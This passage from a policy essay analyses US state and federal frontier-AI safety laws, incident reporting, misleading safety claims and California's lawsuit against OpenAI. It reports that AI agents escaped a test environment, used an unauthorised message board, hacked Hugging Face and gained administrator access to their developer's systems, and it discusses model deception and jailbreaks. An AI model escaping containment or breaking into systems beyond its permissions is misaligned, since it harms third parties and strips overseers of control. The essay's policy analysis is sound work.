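Nobody has to check the results, though. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer picks, but it doesn't approve models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. For a company large enough to be covered,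 $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause was legal, but would have broken this rule if the company had kept it secret.

Employees are another possible check. The law protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or the problem. This part of the law doesn't protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research about a problem, which matters more now that companies are inviting evaluators into their offices.

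### A complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework

The duty to comply had its first public test within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law*, 2026). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour that its framework requires at the High level for cybersecurity.

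OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own for long periods, which it didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

OpenAI may well have meant that. But a company shouldn't get much benefit of the doubt when a document it wrote is ambiguous, and the people relying on the framework could only go by the text. The dispute also suggests that SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that promises 3,000 hours of attacks on its safeguards breaks the law if it stops at 2,500, but it could hardly break a promise of "appropriate" testing.

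### The attack that California didn't count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Under the definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The attack hurt nobody, and nobody has claimed that it caused $1 billion in damage.

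The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The incident comes closest to fitting this category, since the agents escaped their isolated environment and used an unauthorised message board. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so a stricter official might have argued that the exception for tests didn't apply.

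According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm. Companies therefore don't have to report every odd test result, but the state learns of a loss of control only after someone is hurt, unless the company volunteers the information, as OpenAI did.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass someone else's security and compromise their confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face attack.

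The policy advocate Nathan Calvin welcomed the request, although he found it "a little funny" to hear OpenAI talk about supporting SB 53, which it hadn't backed until the governor signed it. OpenAI had also opposed an earlier bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, thinks the veto was a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

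Testing before release might not have prevented the attack either, because it happened during a test. A rule about how companies contain and monitor unreleased models would have been more useful.

### New York and Illinois

The other two state laws follow California's closely, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. All three states require developers to publish a framework and comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026).

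New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. Large developers will also have to identify themselves to the state and help pay for the oversight. Cooley (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

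Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill, adds that it includes rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. As in California, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

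Developers in Illinois will have to report critical incidents to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California allows 15 days. But the Illinois law closely follows California's definitions, so the shorter deadline won't help much if another break-in also falls outside the definition of an incident.

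The audit is the biggest improvement in any of the state laws because someone other than the developer will look at the records. But it is a compliance audit, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the company's rules are good enough.

The auditor may also struggle to check vague promises. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test or got an executive's approval, but deciding whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a weapon is a scientific judgement that would require the same scarce experts the developers compete for.

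### Is a claim of safe margins legal?

Suppose a large developer announces that its new model is within safe margins for biological risk. Its evaluation report, published the same day, shows that the model reached the company's "high" threshold before safeguards were added, and that the company judged the risk acceptable with them in place. This example is close to what happened with Muse Spark 1.1.

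California law prohibits frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive's sincere belief isn't enough if there was no good reason for it.

The statement isn't clearly false. It agrees with the report if "within safe margins" describes the model as customers get it, with its safeguards on. It would be false if the phrase meant that the model's abilities were below the threshold, but the company never quite said that.

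It's easier to argue that the statement is misleading, because most readers won't guess that it depends on filters. The company would reply that it linked to a report with the full explanation. That's a decent answer only for readers who are likely to open the report, such as business customers or regulators.

The state would also have to show that the difference is material. It probably is, since a single jailbreak can make a model dangerous if the company relies on safeguards. But the company could argue that the remaining risk is the same either way, and SB 53 doesn't define "materially".

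The company could even dispute that the statement concerns catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The definition excludes information that a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, other than from another AI model. This argument might work if the "high" rating rests mainly on the model's answers to textbook questions. It is weaker for a model that troubleshoots a particular experiment, because no public source gives advice about that experiment.

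The statement is probably misleading in the everyday sense, but the company would have a good chance of defending it in court. The same-day report is evidence of good faith, and the claim is reasonable if the safeguards have done well in serious tests.

Small changes to the facts could change the outcome. If the company had published the report a month later, readers couldn't have corrected their first impression, and the company would have missed its deadline for publishing a risk summary. If its own testers had found a universal jailbreak that it hadn't fixed, it could hardly claim good faith. If its framework required a filter that it never installed, it would have broken the law even if it had said nothing about margins.

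The AI Act has no similar ban on misleading the public. A company risks a fine if it misleads the Commission in response to a formal request, so a launch post alone wouldn't be covered. If the Commission asked for the model's test results and the company replied only that the model was within safe margins, the reply would be incomplete at best.

A company that signed the Code must justify the margin in its report to the Commission. If it can't, the Commission could conclude that the company hasn't properly assessed or reduced the risk. This rule is better than California's because the company has to support its claim before anyone proves it wrong.

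European consumer law could also apply. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even a factually correct statement can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives the average consumer. But the deception must also be likely to affect what the consumer decides to buy or use. A safety claim about biological weapons may not meet that test, because someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care much about it, even though it matters a great deal to the potential victims of an attack.

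### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's most important case so far relies on laws older than SB 53. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. Its cover page cites the laws on both, but not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case.

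The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it tests its models. According to the complaint, the company said it monitored experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments, but it failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that agents later gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems.

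These are allegations, but the statements the state chose are easier to test in court than a claim of safe margins. A judge can compare a promise of constant oversight with records of who was watching the agents and when. With a claim of safe margins, the judge would have to work out what the company meant by a safe margin before deciding whether it had one.

In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it. He's right that Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other companies, but a court can't tell from that whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

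Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was looking very closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack that month.

The state says OpenAI then obstructed it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a state with subpoena power can't easily get the records, it's hard to see how an outside reader could judge a company's claim from a system card.

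The fines California is seeking from OpenAI may be small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 known incidents as a violation, the total would be $200,000. If it counted every user who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher, since 400 users would bring it to $1 million.

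More importantly, California also wants a court to make OpenAI secure its test environments, monitor its models, and give up any profits from the practices in question, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. SB 53 does not specifically require developers to contain unreleased models. Such a court order would create that duty, but only for OpenAI.

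Fifteen states were jointly demanding answers about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Federal action

The federal government has no law like SB 53, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed that the FTC was investigating AI developers across the industry (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

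The FTC could be well placed to deal with unsupported claims. Under a policy it adopted in the 1980s, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective advertising claim before making it. An advertiser that says a helmet halves head injuries must already have the evidence, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the helmet fails.

If the FTC applied this policy to AI safety, a developer would have to show what its margin was and how it had measured it. The developer would probably reply that "safe margins" is an unmeasurable opinion or general assurance. That might work as a legal defence, but it would be embarrassing for a company to describe its safety test results that way.

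The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

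The accord could still do some good. It includes Meta, which refused to sign the European Code. Companies that hire outside auditors now will also be better prepared for the Illinois law in 2028. But a signatory that ignores the accord faces no fine, so joining it is little evidence that any particular model is safe.

### Enforcing standards that companies wrote

The state laws mostly hold developers to standards that the developers wrote. California requires a company to set thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be. A careful company with strict rules can therefore face more legal risk than a careless one with vague rules. Critics of self-certification can reasonably ask how the public benefits when a court enforces a promise that was too weak.

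The usual defence is that governments don't yet know enough to write better standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology. Californian lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers already had frameworks but did not all report consistently. Making the existing promises binding was a quick way to deal with the inconsistent reporting.

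Tests can become outdated quickly, which is a good argument against writing particular ones into law. If California had chosen a set of hacking puzzles in 2025, they would have been too easy for the best models within a year, and companies would still be reporting the scores. A binding promise makes it harder for a company to quietly drop its safeguards when a rival releases a better model.

But the defence only works if the laws produce useful evidence, and SB 53 may not produce much. Companies can publish summaries in whatever form they like, without stating a margin or a range of error. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on critical incidents, but its figures will be anonymous, and it may cover few incidents if an attack like the one on Hugging Face doesn't count. The state must review some of the law's definitions every year, such as which models count as frontier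 models, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical incident.

Lawmakers could require companies to disclose more without deciding how safe a model must be. They could require each company to state how far a model is from the company's thresholds, how uncertain that figure is, and how many hours people spent attacking the safeguards. Companies would still set their own thresholds, but outsiders could compare them across companies, and auditors would have specific claims to check.

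Congress could also override state laws. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects one in early 2027 at the soonest. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making their own rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national law could release developers from promises that California recently made binding.
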